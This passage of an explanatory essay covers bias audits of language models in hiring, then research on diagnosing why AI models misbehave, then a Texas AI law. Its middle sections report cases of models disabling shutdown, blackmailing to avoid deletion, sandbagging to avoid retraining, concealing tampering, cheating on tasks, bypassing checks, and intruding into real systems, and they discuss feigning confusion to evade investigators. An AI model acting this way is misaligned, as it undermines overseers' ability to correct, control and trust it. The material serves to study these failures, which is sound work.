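GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is almost exactly the same as the one Kline and colleagues found among employers, although Gao and colleagues quote the employers' gap as 1.6 points. None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured white names, and seven favoured Black names by margins that remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues think later methods of training models to behave acceptably caused the reversal. That is plausible, but their only evidence about older models comes from GPT-3.5-turbo, and they did not vary the training.

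Because each model judged both versions of every application, the auditors could count the decisions that changed with the name. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs. Its average gap implies that it accepted only the Black-named candidate in about 2,180 of these and only the white-named candidate in about 1,460. Llama-3.1-8B therefore rejected more Black-named candidates who would have succeeded with a white name than GPT-3.5-turbo did, even though it favoured Black names the most on average.

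Some changes in a model's decisions may be noise, because language models do not always repeat their answers, even at the setting that minimises randomness. A model may also react to a particular name rather than to the group it suggests. An auditor can check for noise by submitting the same application twice, and for reactions to particular names by swapping two names from the same group.

### When the prompt becomes realistic

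Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate removed most of its bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this holds in more realistic hiring conditions. They used four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder about the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. With a simple hiring prompt, the instructions kept racial gaps below 2 points in all four open models tested.

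The next test kept the same instructions but added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". Asking models to reason before answering removed these gaps, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

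The language about diversity in the company descriptions was one possible cause of the gaps. Karvonen and Marks deleted it from Meta's description and ran the test again, but the gaps stayed about the same size, so those phrases were not responsible. A researcher could hardly run this test on an employer, because the staff already know what the company says about itself.

### Editing race and gender inside the model

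With an open model, a researcher can also change the model's internal states instead of the application. As a language model reads a text, each layer represents it as long lists of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of invented cases to find the average activations for Black-associated and white-associated applicants. The difference between these averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction in activation space that tracks race. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

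Let **u** be such a direction, with length 1, and let b be the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. The edit replaces each activation **v** with

**v**′ = **v** − (**v**·**u** − b)**u**.

The term **v**·**u** is the activation's position along the direction. If the group averages are 2 and 4, for example, b is 3, and the edit moves an applicant at 3.8 to 3. Every applicant ends up at the same point along that direction, and the rest of the activation stays the same. Karvonen and Marks made this edit for race and gender, at every layer and every word or word fragment.

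The edit typically reduced the gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5, even though the invented cases looked quite different from the real résumés. The loss in general ability varied by model. On a standard test of knowledge, Mistral Small 24B lost 0.1 points and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7.

The edit can also help explain why a signal matters. In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks replaced the names on the résumés with membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured members from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over members from Georgetown and Emory. The edit greatly reduced this preference, even though the race direction came from cases unrelated to these colleges. This is good evidence that the colleges affected the decisions partly through whatever the names had also activated, and not only through the prestige or location they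 suggest. It doesn't prove that race alone was responsible, because names and colleges may share other associations, such as social class.

### What causes a gap

If a model favours Black-named candidates by five points, the cause may be belief or taste, as with the bail judges. The model may also be imitating decisions described in its training data. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo's gap resembles that of real employers, and its prompt told it to act as an employer. Removing the gap by editing the race direction would not distinguish between these three explanations, because all require the model to represent race.

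Further changes to the prompt might help explain a gap between groups. To test for mistaken beliefs, an auditor could ask the model for predictions or give it accurate figures, as researchers can with judges. If the gap disappeared when the prompt asked for the best performer instead of telling the model to act as a hiring manager, imitation would become a more plausible explanation. The results would still need careful interpretation, because a new sentence can have effects the auditor did not intend. For example, a model that reads statistics about racial groups may become more cautious about race in general.

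Nor does a callback gap measure the fairness gap, which concerns the outcome an agent expects and not the decision it makes.

### What a zero can hide

A name audit changes only the applicant's name, so it can't detect discrimination through other details in the application. Suppose a screening model ignores names but marks down graduates of historically Black colleges. Both candidates in every pair went to the same college, so the audit will find no gap. Removing names from applications wouldn't prevent this discrimination. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and in which the prose of résumés revealed applicants' groups after identifying details were removed.

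A model might also recognise that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models judged applications for jobs and loans and decided how urgently patients needed care. They rated applications one at a time, answered yes or no, or ranked four together. None of the 36 planned comparisons with white applicants showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. The estimated difference in callbacks between Black and white names was 0.2 points in yes-or-no decisions.

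When the four applications were identical except for names suggesting different races, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the models may have been reacting to four near-identical applications rather than to race.

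To disguise the test, Vohra and Ravikiran had the models rank applications of different quality together. Over many lists, each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. The models then suggested that the task was a fairness test only 2% of the time. But because a list no longer contains the same application under two names, the auditor has to estimate the effect of race from averages.

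These estimates can miss small effects. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities in some rankings, the audit measured a disparity of 0.5 standard deviations as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish disparities of 0.1 or less from zero. Their main tests also used short prompts and turned off the models' reasoning where possible, so the results don't show what the same models would do with the company descriptions that produced large gaps in Karvonen and Marks's experiments.

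Auditors can also create gaps between groups by accident. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first improved a candidate's ranking by 0.11 places, about as much as any effect they found for race. An auditor who always listed the white candidate first could easily mistake this for racial bias. In another test, rewording the instructions seemed to bias the models against Black applicants by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. The effect fell to 0.01 when they compared the same applications. The larger figure arose because the two groups' names had been attached to résumés of different quality.

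### Reasons that omit what mattered

A model's explanation of its decision can leave out the influence of the applicant's group, so reading the explanation can't replace the experiment. In one setting that Karvonen and Marks tested, Claude 4 Sonnet interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often than white and male ones. They read its reasoning for the 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the candidate's group and found no mention of race or gender as a factor.

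In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such omissions. One language model reads a few applications and suggests characteristics that might affect decisions. Another produces two versions of each application, one with the characteristic and one without. The model under test then judges both and explains its decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues call a characteristic an unverbalised bias if it shifts decisions significantly in one direction and the explanations cite it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. The term can therefore include characteristics that the model occasionally mentions.

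The study tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models had an unverbalised bias in favour of women, and five had one in favour of applicants with Black-sounding names. Most of these biases were 3 to 5 points. The method also detected some biases that researchers had not thought to look for. For example, QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers, although the job description did not mention languages.

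In one loan application, changing a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. With one version of the sentence, the model rejected the loan on the grounds that the applicant's debts were too high relative to income. With the other, it approved the loan on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Either explanation, read alone, would look like an ordinary judgement about debt. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

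To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply particular biases, either secretly or openly. The method found 85% of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones. It is less reliable when a model mentions a characteristic but dismisses it as irrelevant, as Grok 4.1 Fast often did with applicants' backgrounds. The method counts the dismissal as a mention, so it can exclude a characteristic that did affect the decision. It also misses cases in which the model cites a proxy, such as an activity associated with the group.

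An omission from a model's explanation doesn't show that the model was hiding anything, since the explanation may have little to do with how it reached its decision. Arcuschin and colleagues make no claim about which is happening.

### Differences in spread

James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a statistical objection to audits that applies even when the résumés are identical. Suppose employers think that ability not shown on a résumé has the same average in two groups but varies more in one of them. It follows a bell curve in both groups, with a standard deviation of 10 points in group A and 20 in group B. The table gives the chance that an applicant is good enough for the job.

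| Quality of the résumé | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points below what the job needs | 16% | 31% |
| 10 points above what the job needs | 84% | 69% |

If some employers call back anyone with at least a 20% chance of being good enough for the job and others require 80%, applicants with better odds will get more callbacks. An audit will find that employers favour group B if it uses weak résumés and group A if it uses strong ones, even though these employers dislike neither group and think them equally able on average.

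David Neumark shows that researchers can correct for this by also varying the résumés' qualifications. In the example, a résumé that is 20 points better raises the chance by 68 percentage points for group A and 38 for group B. If employers value the improvement equally in both groups, group B's smaller increase shows that its spread is wider, and the researcher can remove the effect of that difference from the gap.

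Bertrand and Mullainathan varied the quality of their résumés. Better ones raised the callback rate from 8.5% to almost 11% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that employers pay less attention to Black applicants' qualifications, or discount them. The smaller gain could also arise if employers think ability varies more among Black applicants, but that can't explain why Black names received fewer callbacks. Most applicants of both races were unsuccessful, and on this model a wider spread of ability would then have increased callbacks for Black names.

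The objection also depends on what an audit is supposed to detect. It is serious if the audit is meant to show that the employer dislikes the group or thinks less of it on average. It does not undermine a finding of differential treatment, since an employer that rejects someone because of the spread of ability in her group has still treated two identical résumés differently.

### Can race change while all else stays the same?

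According to Phenomenal World (2019), Pearl supports his causal account of discrimination with a test from *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corp.* The test is whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this model of discrimination is wrong. One reason, as *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) explains, is that it treats race as only skin colour, rather than as a social category that affects where people live, which schools they attend and how others treat them. If race has these effects, it makes little sense to imagine the same person with a different race and an otherwise identical life.

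Most researchers reply that they are studying perceived race, which they can change by changing a name. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant view and note that its supporters commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment. If the supporters are right, these studies could establish or discredit discrimination claims in court.

The reply works well for a modest conclusion, because only the name on the page changes and the researcher can observe the response. But the name may also change what the employer assumes about things that aren't on the page, such as whether the applicant comes from a poor neighbourhood. Some people would call this part of perceiving someone as Black and count its effects as effects of race. Others would treat it as a separate assumption that the researcher should hold fixed.

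Experiments can show how much some of these assumptions matter. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned addresses at random and found that an address in a wealthier, whiter or more educated neighbourhood increased callbacks. If employers had been rejecting Black applicants because they assumed those applicants came from poor areas, a good address should have helped Black applicants more than white applicants, but it did not. A researcher can also treat race as a bundle of characteristics and vary the name, the college and the dialect one at a time, though someone has to decide which characteristics belong in the bundle.

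Kohler-Hausmann also objects that discrimination is a "thick" concept, which both describes an action and evaluates it. In her view, calling an action discriminatory requires an account of the social practices that create the groups and a moral theory of how to treat people fairly given those practices, and measuring the effect of a name provides neither.

This matters for audits of language models because many of the gaps they find favour groups that employers have traditionally excluded. Gao and colleagues consider a gap in either direction undesirable, since a screening tool should treat everyone equally. On Kohler-Hausmann's account, that conclusion requires a moral argument about race and hiring as well as a measurement. Arcuschin and colleagues avoid the question by using "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions and leaving others to judge whether it is wrong. One company might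 favour Black applicants by three points to make up for having excluded them, while another favours white applicants by three points to keep excluding Black applicants. The audits would find gaps of the same size, and a regulator who thought only one company had done wrong would need to know why each had acted.

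## Investigating why a language model misbehaved

The developers of a language model also need to know why it acted, because the reason affects what they should do next. Suppose a company catches its coding agent deleting the code that monitors it. The agent may have thought the code was slowing the program down, misread an instruction to tidy the project, or wanted to escape supervision. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about such investigations, points out that a simple safeguard, such as a filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them, would be enough for a confused agent. An agent that wanted to escape supervision would look for a way round the filter, so the company would need stronger and more expensive measures.

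The post calls a harmful action misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm. As with the bail judges, the action alone doesn't show which it was. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) adds that the fault may lie in the mechanism that turns the agent's beliefs and preferences into an action, rather than in the beliefs or preferences themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann called that mechanism the planner.

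Investigators can put a model back in the same situation many times and change one detail, as in the audits of hiring software. They can also read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they act.

### Alarming behaviour with ordinary causes

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which researchers found a harmless explanation for worrying behaviour. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even after being told not to. This looked like self-preservation, but Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that the models were unsure whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown, and that they stopped disabling the mechanism when the instructions gave priority to the shutdown.

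This is good evidence that the models were not determined to keep running. They might still have had a weak preference for it, one that decided what they did when instructions conflicted but gave way to a clear order. To test for this, an investigator could replace the shutdown with an interruption that leaves the model running, such as making the remaining problems unavailable. If the models blocked that just as often, there would be no reason to think they cared about being switched off.

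In another case, models resorted to blackmail when they faced deletion. Their prompt included an instruction to consider what their situation implied for their ability to keep pursuing their goals. Without that instruction, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. In a third case, Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results after researchers planted false and defamatory material about Anthropic in the real results. It apparently took the material for the kind of attack it was trained to ignore.

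The list does not show how often alarming behaviour is harmless, since its purpose was to collect harmless examples. Some of the explanations are also less comforting than others. In one, which involves neither hostility nor confusion, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive steps because its drive to complete users' goals outweighed the risks.

### Forming hypotheses and testing them

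Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz, advised by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, developed a procedure for these investigations in 2026. They first called the work model incrimination and later model forensics. In their paper, *Model Incrimination*, investigators first read the chain of thought to form hypotheses about why the model acted, then change the prompt or the environment and check whether the behaviour changes as each hypothesis predicts. Because nobody knows the true motive, the researchers consider a conclusion well supported only when independent experiments agree on it.

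The paper uses six environments in which models do something concerning. The table summarises six investigations from the paper and its accompanying posts.

| Investigation | Model | What the model did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths test | DeepSeek R1, o3 | Deliberately gave wrong answers | Confusion about what the user wanted |
| Tampered evaluation | DeepSeek R1 | Concealed the tampering | Consistency with an earlier copy of itself |
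| Secret number | Kimi K2 Thinking | Read the answer from a file | Took a shortcut, then defended it as legitimate |
| Type errors | Kimi K2 Thinking | Got round a check on its code | Avoided effort, with no sign that it knew the user would object |
| Prompt writing | Kimi K2 Thinking | Copied test answers into its solution | Poor judgement |
| Funding email | Kimi K2.5 | Warned investors about the company | Several motives, with ethical concern the largest |

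In the maths test, the model finds a document stating that if it scores above 50%, its developers will train the ability away instead of deploying the model. R1 deliberately underperformed in 60.5% of runs and OpenAI's o3 in 31.6%. R1's reasoning suggested that it read the document as a request for a low score. Singh and Kroiz therefore marked the warning as a comment for developers, and separately moved it to a list of deleted text, which implied that the user hadn't meant the model to see it. They also removed a sentence about wanting to see whether the model could be deployed. Together, the changes cut the rate to 4.2% for R1 and zero for o3.

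Singh and Kroiz intended the warning to still apply, so a model that was protecting itself should have kept failing. As with the bombers, this inference works only if the model believes what the investigator intends it to believe. A model that thought the developers had dropped the threat would have stopped underperforming whatever its motive. Singh and Kroiz are less confident about o3 because they did not have its full chain of thought.

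An earlier account of the same work, *Why did my model do that?*, describes a simpler change that worked badly. The researchers added a sentence saying they wanted an accurate picture of the model's maximum ability, but R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. In many of those runs, it acknowledged the sentence but decided that the document mattered more. An investigator who looked only at the scores might have concluded that confusion was not the main cause.

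### Consistency, shortcuts and effort

In the tampered evaluation, R1 finds a note from an earlier copy of itself. The copy writes that it replaced hard questions with easy ones so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 must then state on a form whether it noticed anything suspicious. R1 answered "no" in 46.9% of runs, but in only 7.4% when the note came from a whistleblowing developer. The same change reduced other models' rates by at most half.

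Singh and Kroiz found evidence against two other explanations. R1 seemed to realise that the question covered the note, because it concealed the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs when the earlier copy had tampered for fun. It also didn't seem to find a note from itself much more credible, since it expressed doubt about the two notes at similar rates, 12.2% and 16.6%. In its reasoning, R1 often argued that it was the same model and should therefore act consistently. The tendency also depended on encouragement, because R1 lied much less when the note no longer ended with the hope that it would understand.

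The secret-number task gives the model 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024, with hints that are wrong 30% of the time. Kimi K2 Thinking read the answer from a file in 76.8% of runs, while the more capable Kimi K2.5 did so in 6%. When the hints were always right and an ordinary search was certain to succeed, K2 Thinking still cheated in 8.1% of runs.

Presenting the task as a casual game instead of an assessment reduced K2 Thinking's cheating to 56.5%. The change may not be due to lower stakes alone, because *Why did my model do that?* reports that the casual version also made the model more likely to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick. That probably increased cheating and may have partly offset the effect of lower stakes.

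The type-error investigation tested predictions from two possible explanations. K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a software library, but the library already contained many errors that blocked its work. In 13% of runs it bypassed the check, against its instructions. It did this less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding effort. When asked about the task in the third person, it never advised leaving the errors alone, as it sometimes should have if it had sincerely thought that was right.

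To find out whether K2 Thinking knew the user would disapprove, investigators then let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine. If it knew, it should have preferred a narrow review after taking the shortcut, but it did not. The researchers treat this as only weak evidence that it didn't know, since the model might have misunderstood the choice, suspected a test or been unwilling to hide what it had done.

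The last of the coding cases is harder to judge. K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would help an older model solve maths problems in general, and it copied in the answers to the practice problems. It stopped copying them when the software made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing so. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* interprets the change as a sign of poor judgement. But a model that had been cheating knowingly might also stop, because it would learn from the question that someone cares about the copying.

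### Changing only the recipient

In the funding-email case, Kimi K2.5 had to make an email to investors as persuasive as possible. Among the company's files, it found a legal review revealing that the main client was using the product to monitor and target an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model added concerns about this to the email in 65% of runs, which Singh and Kroiz count as whistleblowing. When they replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, the model never did so.

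They then kept the material the same and changed only who would receive the email.

| Recipient | Runs in which the model disclosed the problem |
|---|---|
| Board | 88% |
| Investors | 65% |
| Company considering a takeover | 56% |
| Reporter | 29% |
| Regulator | 23% |
| Internal newsletter | 16% |
| Landlords | 11% |

Singh and Kroiz conclude that the model was mostly protecting recipients who might lose money by acting on incomplete information. The experiment rules out three other motives as the main one. If the model had objected to the surveillance and wanted to expose it wherever possible, the recipient should have made little difference. A general commitment to telling the whole truth would have applied to landlords too. And if the model had wanted to put public or official pressure on the company, reporters and regulators should have been near the top of the table.

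The model probably wasn't trying to protect the company. Telling the model that disclosure would seriously damage the company left the rate at 64%, and telling it that disclosure would probably destroy the company lowered the rate only to 57%.

But the recipients differ in what people expect an email to tell them, as well as in their financial stake. People expect a funding email to mention serious risks, but they don't expect an email to a landlord to discuss the company's clients. A model that had learned these conventions could produce much the same table without any concern for the recipients. An investigator could separate the two explanations by having the model write to a landlord who is about to grant the company a ten-year lease. If the model warned this landlord much more often than an ordinary one, concern for the recipient would be the better explanation.

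Ethical concern still affected disclosure. When the researchers changed the target of the surveillance from people to vehicles, disclosure to investors fell from 65% to 35%, the largest effect of any single change to the documents. Stating that investors faced no risk reduced it to 54%, and adding an assurance that everything was legal reduced it to 56%. These results fit the table if the surveillance gives the model a reason to disclose and the recipient affects whether it acts on that reason.

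The effect of some reasons became clear only when others were removed. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden changed the rate only from 65% to 59%, which could be due to chance. Once the researchers had removed the ethical, legal and other triggers, the same move reduced the rate from 19% to 3%. An investigator who tested one factor at a time would have missed this effect, just as asking about one death at a time misses a bomber's intention when either of two deaths was enough reason to act.

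### Weighing an assigned goal against a harm

Other evaluations have found models using blackmail, deception or sabotage to protect a goal given in their instructions. The rate of such behaviour does not show why it happens. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) treats each case as a choice between doing a particular harm and losing a particular goal. Its results, published in November, cover one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

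The comparison kept the goal and the harm the same while changing how the model encountered them. In the simplest version, the model read a few lines and chose answer A or B, while in the most elaborate version it had to discover the conflict by searching a simulated mailbox. The comparison also averaged over different wordings and swapped the two options, so that a tendency to answer "A" would not look like a preference for harm.

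Before it answers, a language model gives each possible next word or letter a score. Let d be the score for the harmful option minus the score for refusing. If those are the only two options, then

P(harm) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

To find out what determines d, Jaipersaud and Creager asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose and, separately, which of two harms was more severe. They used the answers to place every goal on one scale and every harm on another. The scales matched the model's preferred answer for 99% of goal pairs and 98% of harm pairs. Together, a goal's importance and a harm's severity explained more than half of the variation in d among conflicts held back from the analysis.

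The combination was additive, so a more important goal raises d by the same amount whatever the harm. For example, if switching to a more important goal raises d by 1, a 50% chance of the model choosing a moderate harm rises to 73%, and a 10% chance of it choosing a severe harm rises to 23%.

Confusion is a poor explanation of the model's choices in the simple version, because a model that didn't understand the stakes would be unlikely to show such a regular pattern. However, the goals came from the instructions, so the pattern doesn't show whether the model valued them for their own sake or gave weight to whatever it was told to pursue.

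The study also explains why a low rate of harm can be misleading. The rate is the share of runs in which the model reaches a decision, multiplied by the share of those decisions that are harmful. If the model reaches a decision in 20 of 100 runs and chooses harm in 15 of them, the rate is only 15%, even though three-quarters of its decisions were harmful. In the multi-step experiments, low rates came mostly from runs that never reached a decision, and less from refusals.

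The rate of harm rose when the model had to act through software tools and fell when it had to discover the facts for itself. A fictional background made the model more likely to refuse, but the order of the conflicts from least to most risky stayed mostly the same. When the model chose a letter before acting, the letter predicted its action almost perfectly.

### Motives in real incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated what the agents did and how they reasoned. It reported in August that they seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, not by stealing the answers. If so, harming Hugging Face was not their ultimate goal, though they were willing to do it. The finding leaves open why they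 wanted to understand the scorer. They might have wanted to learn what the task required, or to score well without doing it.

The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic had incorrectly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, because of a misunderstanding with the company running the tests. It concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since in most runs the models believed that their targets were simulated. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

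Critics responded that a model may adopt a belief because the belief permits what it is already doing. *Why do models task game?* gives some evidence of this, describing how DeepSeek v4 Pro used rough, one-sided calculations to persuade itself that it might have completed a task. If a goal can produce the false belief that excuses an action, the action is hard to classify as either misalignment or a mistake, because the model doesn't know it is doing wrong but would have known if it had reasoned honestly.

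An investigator could insert a sentence into the model's reasoning saying that the target looks real, then let the model continue. A misinformed model should stop, while a model that was rationalising might find another excuse. This test requires recreating the incident. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that investigators need at least the full transcript and a copy of the files, and that even these may not be enough if the model used live internet services.

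### Asking the model

Asking a model about its motives is the simplest way to investigate them, but the answer can depend on how the question is asked. When Kimi K2.5 had to justify its edits to the funding email, it cited investor protection in every whistleblowing run, legal compliance in 97% and ethical concerns in 84%. Yet removing the ethical content had the largest effect on its behaviour. When it had to rank its motives instead, it most often put human rights first, which agrees better with that experimental result.

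K2 Thinking's answers about the secret number were less consistent. After cheating, it said about 80% of the time that reading the file was legitimate. When the researchers asked about the same behaviour in the third person, it never said this. It could recognise the behaviour as illegitimate, but that doesn't prove it thought so while it was cheating.

Models' self-reports sometimes track their behaviour closely. *Emergently Misaligned Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness* (2026) studied models that became harmful after further training on material such as insecure code. The models rated themselves as more harmful than before, without seeing examples of their own behaviour, and as less harmful again after corrective training. *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful* gives correlations of 0.79 to 0.90 between the harmfulness of the models' output, the harmful intent they stated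 and their ratings of themselves. It leaves open whether the models were observing something about themselves or had learned a self-description along with the behaviour.

These models had no particular reason to hide anything, but the 56 models in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) were built to do so. Each has one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and denies it when asked directly. An investigator who suspects deception can't assume that a model is more like the earlier models than the ones in *AuditBench*.

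The chain of thought has similar limits. To test whether R1's remarks about its earlier copy affected its decision, Singh and Kroiz repeatedly deleted them and had the model continue without them. Its deception rate fell from 46.9% to 33.0%, so the remarks had some influence. But this 13.9-point drop was only about a third of the 39.5-point drop from changing the author of the note, so most of the earlier copy's influence seems to have come through something other than those sentences. The written reasons were incomplete, as in the hiring experiments where models didn't mention the applicant's group.

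### Reading activations

Some tools try to explain a model's behaviour by interpreting its activations instead of relying on its own account. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such tools help. Its system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of many prompts and looks for unexpected behaviour. An investigating agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt in each and measuring how much the behaviour changes. In one case, a model made a programming error because the names of two parameters misled it.

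The researchers then gave a different model, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main tests, a transcript and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour, and asked it to estimate the probability that the claim was true. In some tests it could also use one of three tools that read the original model's activations. Its predictions were no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. This result held for two target models and three families of predictors.

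The tools usually detected the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but both were already visible in the transcript. Their output almost never indicated that one caused the other. This fits the distinction between seeing and doing, because reading activations is still observation, even though it happens inside the model. Removing race and gender from a hiring model's activations, by contrast, was an intervention.

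Karvonen and colleagues discuss what the result means for Anthropic, which uses similar tools to investigate its own models before release. Those investigations concern more sophisticated behaviour, which the tools might represent more clearly. Investigators also often want to know what a model believed, such as whether it thought getting round a restriction was legitimate. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a belief is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently without it. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

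CHIVE's results were more useful as training data. Two models trained to predict how edits would change their own behaviour became much better at it, including on a kind of test they hadn't been trained on. In that test, the prompt contains a hint about the answer, and the model has to predict whether it would have answered differently without the hint. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) also uses the CHIVE method to produce training data, from 4,000 prompts that people had given chatbots. Reports from models with this training would be easier to trust than ordinary explanations, because investigators can check a sample of them by making the edits.

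### Language models as judges of motive

Singh and Kroiz used language models to grade thousands of words of reasoning for signs of particular motives. Graders that are too charitable could bias an investigation. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, compared people's judgements of a whistleblower with those of several models. In the main scenario, a doctor reports a colleague for billing an insurer for services he never provided. Compared with people, the models rated the doctor as more concerned for others, less self-interested and less eager to harm the colleague.

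Wu and Shi also asked for free-text explanations of a similar story about an insurance employee. Between 8.5% and 16.3% of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues, compared with at most 1% of answers from Gemma 4 12B. When the story gave the employee a grudge, 55% to 93% of Gemma's answers mentioned such a motive.

Gemma might have detected the malice without reflecting it in its ratings. To check, Wu and Shi trained simple detectors, called linear probes, to identify each motive from the model's activations. The probes' signal for malice was as weak as the ratings, so they found no evidence of suppression. Gemma's ratings for duty and concern for others, however, were higher than the probes' signal.

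Since the characters are fictional, nobody can say whether the people or the models judged them correctly. The study is also about human whistleblowers, and models may judge other AI systems differently. But an investigator who asks a model for possible explanations of a suspicious act could get a list without any hostile ones. Gemma's response to the grudge suggests that the investigator could avoid this by naming the hostile motives and asking the model to look for evidence of each.

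### Is there a motive to find?

A model may seem to have no stable motive when its behaviour changes with the recipient or the wording of a note. Chance can also affect behaviour a good deal. In the secret-number task, the researchers had K2 Thinking continue from two different opening paragraphs, and it cheated in 65% of runs with one and 38% with the other. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* also raises the possibility, which it credits to Jack Lindsey, that one part of a model drives an action while another represents the action as wrong.

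In reply, the post defines a motive as a simple factor that helps to explain a model's behaviour in many contexts, which is close to Dennett's view of beliefs and goals. A motive can then depend on context, as long as it does so predictably. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheats at puzzles despite instructions not to, but it mostly stops when playing against a person, which is a clue to why it cheats.

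This reply works for Kimi K2.5's emails, because the claim that the model protects people with a financial stake predicts what it will do with new recipients. It works less well for DeepSeek v3.2 in the tampered evaluation. Whether that model lied depended on the combination of who had tampered and why, and Singh and Kroiz say they would have little confidence in predicting its response to a new combination. In that setting, attributing a single motive to the model adds little to a list of what it did.

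### Could a capable model feign confusion?

A capable model with a harmful goal might act on it only where confusion would be a plausible excuse. Clarifying the instructions would not expose such a model, because it would behave well once the excuse was gone. Its maths test results would look the same as a confused model's. Singh and Kroiz also ran a version in which the model faced the penalty for scoring below 50%, and R1 underperformed in only about 1% of runs. But a confused model and a self-protective one would both try to score well in that version.

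The main reply is that even a weaker investigator can observe a stronger model in many different situations, and that pretence is hard to keep up in all of them. Real confusion should cause errors whether or not they benefit the model. An investigator could therefore write two equally ambiguous sets of instructions, so that misreading the first would help the model avoid retraining and misreading the second would make retraining more likely. If the model misread only the first, its errors would be hard to explain as confusion. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* similarly recommends checking whether bad behaviour varies with the model's own interests and the level of oversight. According to the post, these methods would not work on a superintelligent system.

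Investigators can also measure how easily their methods mislead them. The post proposes testing the methods on two models that take the same harmful action, one knowingly and one by mistake. In a trial version, both models had to repay a friend. One had secret instructions to send the money to an email address that differed from the friend's by one letter. The other made an honest payment, but the researchers then edited its records so that the wrong address appeared everywhere. The money went to the same address in both cases, but a good investigation should incriminate only the first model.

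## A Texas law that requires intent to discriminate

Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a regulator who suspects a company of discriminating with AI has to prove that someone intended to discriminate. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 149), now part of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class", such as a race, sex or religion. Under the act, a disparate impact, meaning an unequal effect on such a class, "is not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate".

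A much broader 2024 draft of the law, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, covered any "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disadvantaged people on protected grounds. According to Mondaq's *Texas' AI Law Is Now In Effect* (2026), businesses objected to this version, which would have made even unintentional bias illegal, and the bill never left committee. In March 2025 its sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, proposed HB 149 instead, which Fisher Phillips' *Texas Two Step* describes as a "soft-touch" approach.

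### Whose intention counts

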